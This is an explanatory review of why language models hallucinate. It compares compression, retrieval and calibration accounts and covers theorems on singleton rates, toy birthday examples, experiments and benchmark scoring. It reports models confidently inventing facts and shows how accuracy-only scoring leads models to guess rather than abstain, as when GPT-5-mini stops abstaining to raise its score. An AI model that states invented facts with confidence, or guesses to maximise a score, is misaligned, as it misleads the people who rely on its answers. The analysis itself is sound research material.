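# Why Language Models Hallucinate: Compression, Retrieval and Calibration Explanations Compared

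## What has to be explained, and the ideas the explanations share

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text and writes by drawing from those probabilities one word at a time. These models sometimes produce plausible, confidently stated falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues report that on 11 May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model with about 600 billion parameters, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. They told the model to answer with a day and month, and only if it knew the date. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January in three separate attempts, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

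An explanation has to account for why the model gave a date even though the prompt invited it to decline, and why the date changed with each attempt. Because the three dates differed, at least two had to be wrong. A model that had picked up one wrong date from a web page would probably have repeated it.

Newer models behave the same way. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tests models with the question of what the letters PGGB stand for. In November 2025, ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none of the models declined to answer or asked for context.

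### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers have no settled definition of "hallucination". In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers with the word in their titles from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 first authors, of whom 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work had done so. The distinction matters in practice because a wrong date stated without any hedge doesn't warn the reader to look elsewhere, as "I don't know" would.

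Kim and colleagues count a reply as confident if its wording does not openly express doubt. The model may still assign the answer a low probability, and the three different birthdays suggest that DeepSeek-V3 did not assign a high probability to any of them.

False statements made from memory also differ from statements that misreport a document in the prompt. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives examples of both. In one, a model names Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia. In the other, a model reads a passage about plastic harming marine life and wrongly includes disrupted city recycling when listing the harms the passage describes. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) treats both as inaccurate modelling of some reference world. This definition helps benchmark designers because it requires them to specify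 which world they mean.

The separation matters more for the study of causes. Kalai and Vempala (2024) argue in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that there is no clear statistical reason why a model must misreport a source, because anyone who can check answers against the source can filter out the wrong ones. This check isn't possible for a birthday that is missing from the training text.

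Some errors fit neither description. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3. The information was in the prompt, and DeepSeek's later reasoning model R1 counts letters reliably. The dispute over causes is mostly about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which cannot be inferred from any pattern.

### How developers train a model

Developers build a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it predicts each token in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. A token may be a word or part of a word. Multiplying the next-token probabilities gives the probability of a whole passage, so a model that predicts tokens well also fits the distribution of texts.

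Pretraining lowers cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the actual text. Suppose the training text contains the sentence "Ana Ruiz was born on 12 May". If the model gave "12 May" a probability of 1/2 at that point, the loss on the date is 1 bit. At a probability of 1/365 the loss is 8.5 bits, and at zero it is infinite.

This procedure doesn't label statements as true or false. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, the model gets only positive examples of fluent language. The cross-entropy loss is large when the model gives almost no probability to a date that then appears in the text. Probability left on false dates raises the loss only indirectly, by leaving less for the true one.

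Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant using sample answers, human ratings and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can also use post-training to encourage abstention, which means saying "I don't know" or otherwise declining to answer.

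A system can in principle avoid hallucinating by abstaining when it does not know the answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never hallucinates. It answers questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. An explanation of hallucination therefore has to account for why training does not lead models to do the same.

### A world of birthdays, and three measures of information

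In a toy world of 1,000 people, where nobody was born on 29 February, each person has one true birthday and 364 possible false ones. One birthday claim in 365 is true, so there are 1,000 true claims and 364,000 false ones. Birthdays are spread evenly over the year, and names give no hint of them. A model can learn that a birthday consists of a day and a month, and can then produce well-formed claims, but knowing this format doesn't help it tell true claims from false ones.

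Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. It is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of p·log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of each outcome. If all 365 birthdates are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits per person, so storing all 1,000 birthdays exactly takes about 8,500 bits.

Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another, as the average drop in entropy. For example, if a notebook records only the month of each birthday, a reader still faces about 30 possible dates per person, or 4.9 bits of uncertainty. The notebook therefore carries 8.5 − 4.9 = 3.6 bits about each birthday. A notebook of grammar rules carries zero bits about birthdays, however long it is.

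*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) defines a model's memory budget as the mutual information between the trained parameters and a set of facts. The budget cannot exceed the entropy of the parameters, and it can be far smaller because the same parameters must support language and reasoning as well as arbitrary facts.

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions P and Q it is the sum of P·log₂(P/Q) over all outcomes, which is the average extra loss, in bits, from predicting with Q when outcomes follow P. Suppose that after a person's name the training text continues "was born on" 90% of the time and "was born in" 10% of the time, while a model gives each continuation 50%. The model's loss is 1 bit for either continuation, so its cross-entropy is also 1 bit. The entropy of the 90/10 split accounts for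 0.47 bits of this, and the remaining 0.53 bits are the KL divergence. Training cannot change the entropy of the text, so it can lower cross-entropy only by lowering the divergence. The order of the distributions matters, since swapping P and Q in this example gives 0.74 bits. Papers that use natural logarithms give the divergence in nats, and 0.53 bits equal 0.37 nats.

All three families of explanation use KL divergence, but they apply it to different pairs of distributions, so a result about one of these divergences does not automatically apply to the others. In pretraining, the divergence is measured from the distribution of the text to the model's distribution. Guo and Li measure it between the distributions of the scores a model gives to true claims and to false ones. *Predictable Compression Failures* (Chlon, Karim and Awada, 2025) studies yes-or-no questions about supplied evidence,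 and measures it between a reference probability of "yes" and the model's own.

### Two kinds of calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. Researchers have applied this idea to language models in two ways.

To define generative calibration, Kalai and Vempala group pieces of information by the probability that a model generates them. The model is calibrated if, in every group, the average frequency of those pieces in its source text equals that probability. Kalai and Vempala apply the test to facts rather than single words because old trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, pass at the word level but write mostly gibberish.

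A model has correctness calibration if a share p of the answers it gives with confidence p is correct. The confidence can be the figure the model states, or it can be estimated by repeated sampling. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) use sampling in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They put the same question to a model many times and have another model group the answers that mean the same, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". If the largest group holds 70% of the answers, the confidence is 70%. For a calibrated model, the majority answer should be right on 70% of such questions.

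A model can have either kind of calibration without the other. Suppose the training text states each of the 1,000 true birthdays equally often and contains nothing else, and a model generates all 365,000 possible claims with equal probability. The claims then form a single group. Each has probability 1/365,000, which is also their average frequency in the text, so generative calibration is perfect. Yet 364 of every 365 statements are false. If the model makes them as flat assertions, which a reader takes as 100% confidence, its correctness calibration is very poor, because only 0.3% of them are correct.

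This model would look better calibrated if it were tested by repeated sampling. Asked many times for one person's birthday, it gives each date about once in 365 tries, which matches each date's one-in-365 chance of being right. The uncertainty shows in the spread of the answers but not in their wording, much as with the three birthdays given for Kalai.

The opposite case is a model that has stored 400 of the birthdays, states those with full confidence, and replies "I don't know" about the other 600 people. It never hallucinates, and its correctness calibration is perfect because every confident answer is correct. But it fits the training text badly, because 60% of its output is a sentence that never occurs there, and it gives no probability to the 600 true claims that make up 60% of the text.

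The difference between generative and correctness calibration explains some remarks that otherwise look contradictory. The 2026 Nature paper by Kalai and colleagues, which is about generative calibration, concludes that models which do not hallucinate "should be poorly calibrated", and does not present this as a criticism. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026), which is about correctness calibration, states that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards worsens calibration and increases hallucination, and treats this as a defect to repair.

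Kalai and Vempala reprint OpenAI's calibration curves for GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning to illustrate how post-training worsens a model's calibration. The curves come from a multiple-choice test, and Kalai and Vempala note in the caption that this is not generative calibration. The curves are therefore at best indirect support for a claim about generative calibration.

### What the model lacks

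An older, informal explanation treats a language model as a lossy copy of the web, too small to keep everything it was trained on. Guo and Li cite several papers that turn this idea into theory, but object that it doesn't explain the form of the errors. One would expect a small memory to forget. A lossy copy of Kalai's biography might yield "sometime in autumn" or nothing at all, but DeepSeek-V3 produced exact, wrong dates. More precise explanations differ over what the model lacks.

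Compression accounts attribute hallucination to the model's limited memory. Guo and Li prove that when the memory budget is too small, the optimal strategy under a cross-entropy loss is to accept all the true claims and some of the false ones with the same confidence.

Retrieval accounts hold that a model hallucinates because it lacks access to the information it needs. In some cases, the fact is stored in the model's parameters, but the question fails to retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) argues that this explains many errors. In other cases, which Chlon and colleagues analyse, the prompt contains too little information to determine the answer.

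According to calibration explanations, language models hallucinate because they have no basis for telling a rare truth from a falsehood, and are later given no reason to admit it. Kalai and colleagues argue that a model fitted to text makes errors on arbitrary facts at about the singleton rate, which is the share of training facts that appear exactly once. They argue that scoring by accuracy then favours guessing over abstaining, because a guess at someone's birthday earns a point one time in 365 and an abstention never does.

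Like "calibration", "recall" has different meanings in these literatures. Calderon and colleagues use it to mean reaching a fact that the parameters already hold. Guo and Li use it as in "precision and recall", to mean the share of true claims that a model accepts as true. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) uses the second meaning in its result that the hallucination rate cannot fall to zero when the information budget per fact is bounded and recall is above some fixed level. From here on, this report uses "recall" only for reaching a stored fact. It calls the share of true claims accepted the fact acceptance rate, and the share of false claims accepted the false-positive rate.

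"Compression failure" is just as easy to misread. Chlon and colleagues use it for cases where the prompt supplies too little evidence, whatever the size of the model, but it suggests a model whose memory is too small for its facts. It is clearer to use "memory budget" for what the parameters retain and "evidence budget" for what the prompt would have to supply.

The accounts are not strict rivals, because each sets aside a cause that another relies on. Guo and Li assume a closed world in which every claim absent from training counts as false. A model with enough memory could then sort all claims correctly, so gaps in the data cannot cause its errors in this setting. The lower bound that Kalai and colleagues prove holds for any learning algorithm, however much memory it has, so limited memory cannot be the cause in their setting. Both theorems can apply to the same model, each to different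 facts. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) accordingly presents compression as one separable mechanism, not a complete theory.

The evidence for failures of recall is harder to explain with the other two accounts. If a model can complete a fact in its original context but gets it wrong when asked a plain question, the fact was in the training data and survived compression, so the error must have another cause.

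## Calibration in pretraining: why a model that fits its text well invents rare facts

The calibration account starts from facts about people and events that a model cannot have stored because its training text never stated them. New text will include some of these facts, so a model that predicts text well has to reserve some probability for them. Kalai and Vempala prove that when a model reserves the right amount, nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

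### What the theorem assumes

Kalai and Vempala use "factoid" for a plausible piece of information, true or false, that no rule can confirm. Their example is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday because of the reviews, which a reader could not work out without having seen it. Their theorem leaves out facts they call systematic, such as that 17 is less than 252,395, which anyone can work out even if nobody has ever written it down. They see no statistical reason for a model to get systematic facts wrong.

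Kalai and Vempala assume that a fixed source produces the training documents independently, that each document contains at most one factoid, and that every factoid is true. Real training text contains errors and repeated documents, and the world it describes changes, so these assumptions should make the model's task easier. But they concede that having several facts in one document might help a model hallucinate less, and their bound would not cover that case.

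Two more assumptions concern the claims that the text leaves out. False factoids must far outnumber true ones, and after training, all unseen factoids must be equally likely to be true, which Kalai and Vempala call regularity. Birthdays satisfy regularity only roughly. Once the text gives Ana Ruiz's birthday as 12 May, claims that she was born on any of the other 364 dates are certainly false, while every date remains possible for someone the text never mentions. A looser version of the assumption allows for such cases but gives a weaker bound.

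The theorem also uses a measure of how far a model is from generative calibration, called miscalibration. This is the share of the model's probability that would have to move between groups of equally probable factoids for each group's total to match its total in the source. It is 0 for a calibrated model and at most 1.

### Estimating how much the text has missed

A method that goes back to Alan Turing, and that I. J. Good published in 1953, uses a text to estimate the total probability of the facts it leaves out, even though nobody can count them. Suppose a training sample contains ten birthday statements: three about Ana, two about Ben, two about Chloe, and one each about Dev, Eva and Finn. The method estimates the chance that an eleventh statement from the same source will be about someone new.

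If we set aside each of the ten statements in turn, the other nine mention the same person when the statement is about Ana, Ben or Chloe, but not when it is about Dev, Eva or Finn. Three of the ten statements would therefore have been about a new person to someone who had read the other nine, which suggests a 30% chance that the next statement will be too. This 30% is the singleton rate, which Kalai and Vempala call the monofact rate. It is a share of the ten statements, not of the six people.

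Ten statements give only a rough estimate. With a million statements, the estimate is within about 0.6 percentage points of the true figure in at least 99% of samples, according to a guarantee that Kalai and colleagues restate in their 2025 preprint.

Under the theorem, a model may memorise the birthdays of Dev, Eva and Finn after one reading. The singletons only indicate how many other people the source could still mention, and the predicted hallucinations are about those people. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) comes close to the mistaken conclusion that the model must get all three birthdays wrong when it states that a model must learn the publication date of *The Shining* through repetition, which the theorem does not require.

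### From unseen facts to false statements

A calibrated model trained on the ten statements assigns about 30% of its probability to people outside the sample. The sample shows roughly how often new people come up, but it contains no information about their birthdays. Only one in 365 of the model's statements about them is therefore true, so about 29.9% of everything it generates is false.

The general proof follows the same route. A calibrated model gives unseen factoids nearly the same total probability as the source does. Some of that probability belongs to unseen factoids that happen to be true, but this part is small, because true factoids are rare and the model cannot pick them out. The rest falls on falsehoods. In at least 99% of cases, Kalai and Vempala find, the hallucination rate is at least

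singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents. The third term is negligible for lunches, since almost every combination of person, food, place and date is false. It is far from negligible for birthdays, where it comes to 300/364, or 0.82. At this level of certainty the 2024 bound gives no information about birthdays unless more than 82% of the statements are singletons. The later theorem by Kalai and colleagues removes this weakness.

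Kalai and Vempala also show that this minimum cannot be raised much in general. They construct an algorithm that memorises every fact in the training text and spreads a probability equal to the singleton rate evenly over all unseen factoids. This algorithm is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates no more often than the singleton rate.

The bound applies separately to each type of fact. If half of all posts about lunches appear only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. Books and articles should have a low singleton rate, because each title tends to appear on web pages, in CVs and in several indexes. The bound therefore predicts few invented references, yet language models became notorious for inventing them. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity, rather than calibration, may be responsible.

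### Generation compared with classification

Kalai and colleagues later derived the singleton bound from a more general result, which they published in Nature in 2026. The general result links the errors a model generates to the errors it would make in is-it-valid classification, the task of telling valid statements from errors.

They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors, and write |V| and |E| for the number of texts in each. The source produces only valid texts. An is-it-valid test takes half of its examples from the source and the other half at random from E, with every error equally likely. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. The classifier accepts a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and rejects it otherwise. The theorem then states that

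error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The error rate on the left is the probability that the model generates a text from E. The term δ is the difference between the total probability of all texts above the threshold in the source and their total probability under the model. It is a weak measure of generative miscalibration because it measures the mismatch at only one threshold.

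The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. The classifier accepts an error only when the model gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, but the text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. Each wrongly accepted text therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the misclassification rate.

The other mistake is to reject valid texts. Suppose 20% of what the source produces falls below the threshold. The source produces only valid texts and supplies half of the test, so these mistakes make up 10% of the test. The model must also give texts below the threshold a total probability of at least 20% − δ. Very little of this can go to valid texts, because there are at most |V| of them below the threshold, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least 20% − |V|/|E| − δ, must go to errors. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

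### The bound in the birthday world

The toy world of 1,000 people has 1,000 true birthday claims and 364,000 false ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.003 and the threshold is 1/364,000. Suppose the source mentions everyone equally often and the training text has so far covered 800 people. The four models below have all memorised those 800 birthdays perfectly. They differ only in how much probability they give to claims about the other 200 people, and each model spreads that probability evenly over all 73,000 possible claims. The last column gives the average cross-entropy loss on new text from the source.

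| Probability given to unseen people | δ | Lower bound on error rate | Actual error rate | Loss per statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | below zero | 0% | infinite |
| 1% | 0.19 | 0.7% | 1.0% | 12.29 bits |
| 20% | 0 | 19.7% | 19.9% | 11.67 bits |
| 50% | 0 | 19.7% | 49.9% | 11.95 bits |

The model that gives 20% of its probability to unseen people is calibrated, because those people make up 20% of the source. Each claim about them has a probability of 1/365,000, just under the threshold, so the classifier rejects them all, including 200 that are true. Those 200 are a fifth of the valid half of the test, or 10% of the whole test. Doubling that 10% and subtracting 0.3% gives the bound of 19.7%.

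The model that only repeats what it has read never makes an error. Its classifier makes the same mistakes as the calibrated model's, but its δ is 0.20, which cancels the bound. A model that always answers "I don't know" also avoids errors, but its δ is close to 1 unless the training text is full of abstentions, as Horokh and Rizzo (2026) point out in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture that Kalai gave at MIT in March 2026.

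Adding abstentions to the training text does not stop a calibrated model from inventing facts. In the version of the theorem that includes questions, Kalai and colleagues let the source of the training text abstain on each question with some fixed probability. Suppose that probability is 60% for questions about birthdays. A calibrated model then also abstains 60% of the time, whether or not the person appeared in its training text. It still answers 40% of the questions about people who did not appear, and almost all of those answers are wrong. The writers of the training text said "I don't know" when they did not know the answer, which does not indicate which facts the model lacks.

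For the setting with questions and abstentions, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability, the error rate is at least s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ, where s is the singleton rate, w is the number of wrong answers per question and N is the number of training examples. Singletons now include only questions that the text answers exactly once. For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million examples, the first correction is 0.5 percentage points and the second is 1.5, so a model with δ = 0 must err at least 18.0% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also give an efficient, calibrated algorithm that would err at most 20.1% of the time in this case. With only 10,000 examples, the second correction is 90 points and the bound is useless. Their summary that 20% singletons imply at least 20% hallucinations is therefore rounded and applies only to very large training sets.

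The model's output cannot depend on answers it has never seen, so the proof for unseen questions can treat those answers as drawn at random after training. However the classifier labels the 365 dates for an unseen person, its expected misclassification rate on that person is exactly one half. The error bound doubles this rate, which gives 1, so unseen questions add their full probability to the bound.

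### Why models learn spelling but not birthdays

The same training procedure produces models that rarely misspell words. The classification result explains this by linking generated errors to how hard it is to learn to tell valid text from invalid text. Common words and grammatical patterns recur in thousands of documents, and a model can apply the patterns it has learned to new sentences. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so a model can't infer one person's birthday from other people's.

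Learning theory expresses the difference with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of rules can label in every possible way. Take the claim "was born on 1 May" for each of the 1,000 people. Any subset of these claims could be true, so the VC dimension of birthdays is at least 1,000, and it rises with every new person. Learning 999 of the answers tells you nothing about the last. Horokh and Rizzo report Kalai's explanation that grammar can be described more briefly and has a lower VC dimension.

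A model can learn a fact that follows no pattern if the fact is repeated often enough. A country's capital is fairly arbitrary, but it appears so often that the singleton rate for capitals is zero. The bound is then uninformative, and Kalai and colleagues observe that models rarely get capitals wrong.

A model can also fail on a pattern because it is the wrong kind of model. Kalai and colleagues use the trigram model as an example. It should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence starting with "He" with "his mind". But a trigram model uses only the last two words, "out of", so it makes the same prediction for both sentences and errs at least half the time, however much text it is trained on. Neither rare facts nor calibration causes this error. Kalai and colleagues suggest that invented references may be similar, since a neural network stores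 titles less reliably than a database would.

### Experiments with rare facts

Kalai and Vempala's theorem concerns idealised text, and checking it on a web-scale corpus would require knowing every fact in the source. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, built their own sources, so they knew which statements were true and how often each occurred.

They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each fact was a row from the film database IMDb, listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They copied each row a random number of times, drawn from a Pareto distribution, in which most values are small and a few are very large. They then sampled 10,000 rows for training. Changing the shape of the distribution changed the share of rows that appeared only once.

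As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%, which supports the predicted direction. The bound subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate, so the hallucination rate could be only half the singleton rate if the models were also badly calibrated. Miao and Kearns did find that miscalibration rose with the singleton rate. They report that the exact coefficients varied between models and datasets, and they use the bound as a qualitative guide.

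They then fine-tuned four older language models, two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. Each biography gave a person's name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer. The singleton rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and lower rates again led to less hallucination and faster learning.

To test miscalibration separately, Miao and Kearns held the singleton rate fixed and showed the models some examples more often. In one experiment with T5-Small, at a singleton rate of 27.65%, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in training. Miscalibration rose and the hallucination rate in free generation fell by about 40%, while the model's accuracy when asked for particular facts stayed about the same. Without the extra repetition, accuracy kept improving slowly but hallucination remained higher.

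Late repetition reduced hallucination in both T5 models but increased it in both GPT-2 models. Repetition at the start of training cut GPT-2's hallucination by 8–10%. Repeating at both stages helped neither type of model. The theorem allows for a miscalibrated model to hallucinate less, but it does not guarantee that any particular kind of miscalibration will have this effect. Miao and Kearns think that repetition moves probability from uncertain statements to well-learned ones. They warn that the model may then state the repeated facts too often.

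Kalai and colleagues write that this work largely corroborates the link between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration. The results support the direction of the effect, but the design leaves other explanations open. The training sample size stayed at 10,000, so a lower singleton rate also meant fewer different facts to remember. At 99.8% singletons the sample contains almost 10,000 different facts, while at 15.5% it can contain at most 5,775. If limited memory caused the errors, there would also be fewer of them at the lower rate. The bigram models could also drift from one film to another wherever two rows shared an item, such as a director. Miao and Kearns found that models with a longer context hallucinated less, as expected if some of the errors came from a poor model and not from rare facts.

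### Does training force calibration?

The theorems allow a model to avoid hallucination by being miscalibrated. To rule this out for base models, Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining removes miscalibration. They consider multiplying the probability of every text above the threshold by a common factor, then rescaling so that the total is 1. They show that, at a factor of 1, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the factor has size δ. If δ is not zero, a small adjustment to the factor lowers the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. This holds for any model flexible enough to make the adjustment.

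In the birthday table, raising the probability that the model gives to statements about unseen people from 1% to 20% lowers the loss by 0.62 bits per statement, but raises the error rate from 1.0% to 19.9%. A developer who looked only at the loss would therefore choose the model that hallucinates more.

The argument depends on measuring the loss on new text. On the 800 statements already seen, the model that only repeats them has a lower loss than the calibrated model, at 9.6 bits per statement against 10.0. Repeated training on the same small text can therefore push a model away from calibration and towards repetition. Kalai and colleagues' argument fits large-scale pretraining better, because much of the text is new to the model and developers check the loss on held-out text.

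Direct evidence on large models is more limited. Kalai and colleagues note that anyone with access to a model's probabilities could estimate δ by comparing how many real texts and how many generated texts lie above the threshold. But their evidence that base models are calibrated comes from related measures, such as GPT-4's multiple-choice results. Kalai and Vempala say the fuller calibration measure in their 2024 theorem is computationally intractable for many models.

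Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether calibration is needed to explain hallucination. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements outside its training data. Every hallucination is such a statement, because the training data contain no errors. The converse also holds with high probability, because most unseen statements are false and the model cannot distinguish the true ones. Calibration matters here only because it forces a model to innovate when the text leaves out much of the source. An uncalibrated model that innovates will hallucinate too. It can avoid hallucination only by saying nothing new, like the model in the first row of the table, which can never state the 200 true birthdays it has not read.

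This also explains why miscalibration can increase hallucination. The model that gives 50% to unseen people is miscalibrated, and it hallucinates two and a half times as often as the calibrated one. Differentially private training limits how much a model can learn from any single example, to protect the people in the data. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports a real case in which the miscalibration caused by this training increased hallucination. The effect of miscalibration depends on whether it moves probability towards facts the model has learned or away from them.

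### When the text states every fact

Guo and Li object that the calibration assumption forces a model to put probability on unseen facts. In their closed world, the training text contains every true fact, so calibration no longer forces this. If the text covers all 1,000 birthdays and the model stores them, the classifier makes no mistakes, δ is zero, and the lower bound on the error rate is −0.3%. Since an error rate can't be negative, this bound gives no information, and any hallucinations there must have another cause, such as limited memory.

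The objection limits what the theorem explains without refuting it. Its practical importance depends on how close real text comes to stating everything. Kalai and Vempala expect singletons to persist even in a corpus that covers the whole web. In many collections that follow a power law, the share of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection grows. Unremarkable facts in the minutes of public meetings may appear nowhere else. Developers also remove duplicate documents from training text, which can turn repeated facts into singletons.

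More data helps by leaving fewer facts unseen. Das and Srivastava examine whether more data could also make a model's new statements more reliable. In the 2024 paper, a version of the bound that drops part of the regularity assumption weakens as the corpus grows. With the proportions of the birthday world, it becomes vacuous after about 363 training statements. Das and Srivastava prove bounds that do not weaken in this way. A larger corpus may make a model less likely to go beyond its training data, but when the model states an arbitrary fact absent from that data, the statement is still almost certainly false.

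### Why calibrated judgements need not be false

The title claim of Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* holds for generative calibration but not for correctness calibration. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* makes the difference precise by considering a model that scores each claim from 0 to 1 according to its confidence that the claim is true. An oracle that gives every true claim 1 and every false claim 0 has perfect correctness calibration, and it accepts all the facts with a false-positive rate of zero.

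The paper adds that such an oracle may be impossible to learn from a given training set. But a model can avoid false positives without perfect knowledge. The calibrated model trained on 800 of the 1,000 birthdays can give a score of 1 to those 800 claims, 0 to the other dates for those people, and 1/365 to every claim about the remaining 200 people. These scores are perfectly calibrated. If the model asserts only claims that score above 0.9, it states 800 true birthdays, abstains on the other 200, and never hallucinates. When the same model generates text freely, 19.9% of its statements are false.

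Calibrated scores alone guarantee less than this. If a model accepts the claims that score at least 0.9, calibration ensures that at least 90% of them are true. In the birthday world, a model could accept all 1,000 true claims and 111 false ones and still meet this standard. One in ten of its assertions would be wrong, even though its false-positive rate would be only 0.03% (111 of 364,000 false claims).

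The generative theorem can therefore apply even to a model that has the information it needs to abstain. In this example, the model's scores separate the birthdays it has read from those it has not, and it hallucinates only because it has to reproduce the source's mix of statements. Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. Whether it does so after pretraining depends on what developers then reward.

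## Calibration after pretraining: scoring that rewards guessing

In the toy world, the model that states the 800 birthdays it has read and abstains on the other 200 has an accuracy of 80%. If it guesses a date for each of the 200 instead, it gets about 0.5 more birthdays right on average. Its error rate rises from zero to almost 20%, but its accuracy also rises, to 80.05%, so a leaderboard based on accuracy ranks the guessing model above the abstaining one.

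### Why guessing beats abstaining

Under accuracy scoring, a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. In their Nature paper, Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is then never the best response to a question that has a correct answer. Because there are finitely many possible answers and one is right, at least one has a nonzero chance of being correct. Giving that answer earns more on average than abstaining, however small the chance.

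A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose a wrong answer costs L points, and the model's best answer has a probability p of being right. Answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average, and abstaining earns 0. Answering is therefore worthwhile only if p is above the threshold

t = L/(1 + L).

The table gives the average score for answering at four penalties. The second column gives the threshold, and a negative score means the model should abstain.

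| Penalty L | Threshold t | Random birthday (p = 1/365) | p = 60% | p = 80% | p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.003 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.99 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.99 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −8.97 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

An examiner can create the same incentives without negative marks by giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for an abstention. At L = 3, an abstention earns 0.75 points.

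Even a small penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking of models. Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, ranked first on accuracy, with 20.6% of its answers correct and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. They then added an instruction that only correct answers earn credit. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, against 20.2% for o4-mini under the same instruction, but its error rate rose to 76.7%. GPT-5-mini had gained 5.8 percentage points of correct answers and 55.9 points of errors, so deducting just over a tenth of the credit for a correct answer for each error would have cancelled the gain.

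### What popular benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards in mid-2025 to find out how common accuracy scoring is. The benchmarks included tests of graduate-level science, competition mathematics, software repair and instruction following. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know".

The exception was WildBench, which uses language models to grade replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that does not help the user gets 3 or 4 points, and a fair reply with some problems, such as hallucinations, gets 5 or 6. A model that abstains can therefore score lower than one that invents part of its answer.

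The survey covers the best-known tests but not everything developers measure. Kalai and colleagues note that some less prominent tests treat "I don't know" as the right answer, and that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. They argue that such measures have little influence while the best-known scores still reward guessing.

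The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a prominent composite of nine evaluations, now gives some credit for abstaining. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on a factual test called AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index. Another 5% depends on how often a model abstains, rather than answering wrongly, on the questions it does not get right. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 25 wrong, and abstains on 25. One more guess raises the index by about 0.05 points if it is right and lowers it by 0.10 if it is wrong, so guessing improves the expected score only when the chance of being right is above about two-thirds. A penalty of L = 2 would create roughly the same incentive. However, most of the remaining weight is on pass-or-fail tasks, which give no credit for admitting failure.

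### The Nature experiment

A fixed penalty can't suit every use, because a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than one about the load limit of a lift. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, which state the scoring rule in the question, whereas closed rubrics leave it out. They then tested which kind of evaluation would encourage a developer to adopt a technique that reduces hallucination.

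A February 2026 experiment tested a proposed mitigation on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each model answered every question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the first answer stood, and otherwise the output was "I don't know". The baseline was the average score of the same two answers without the check.

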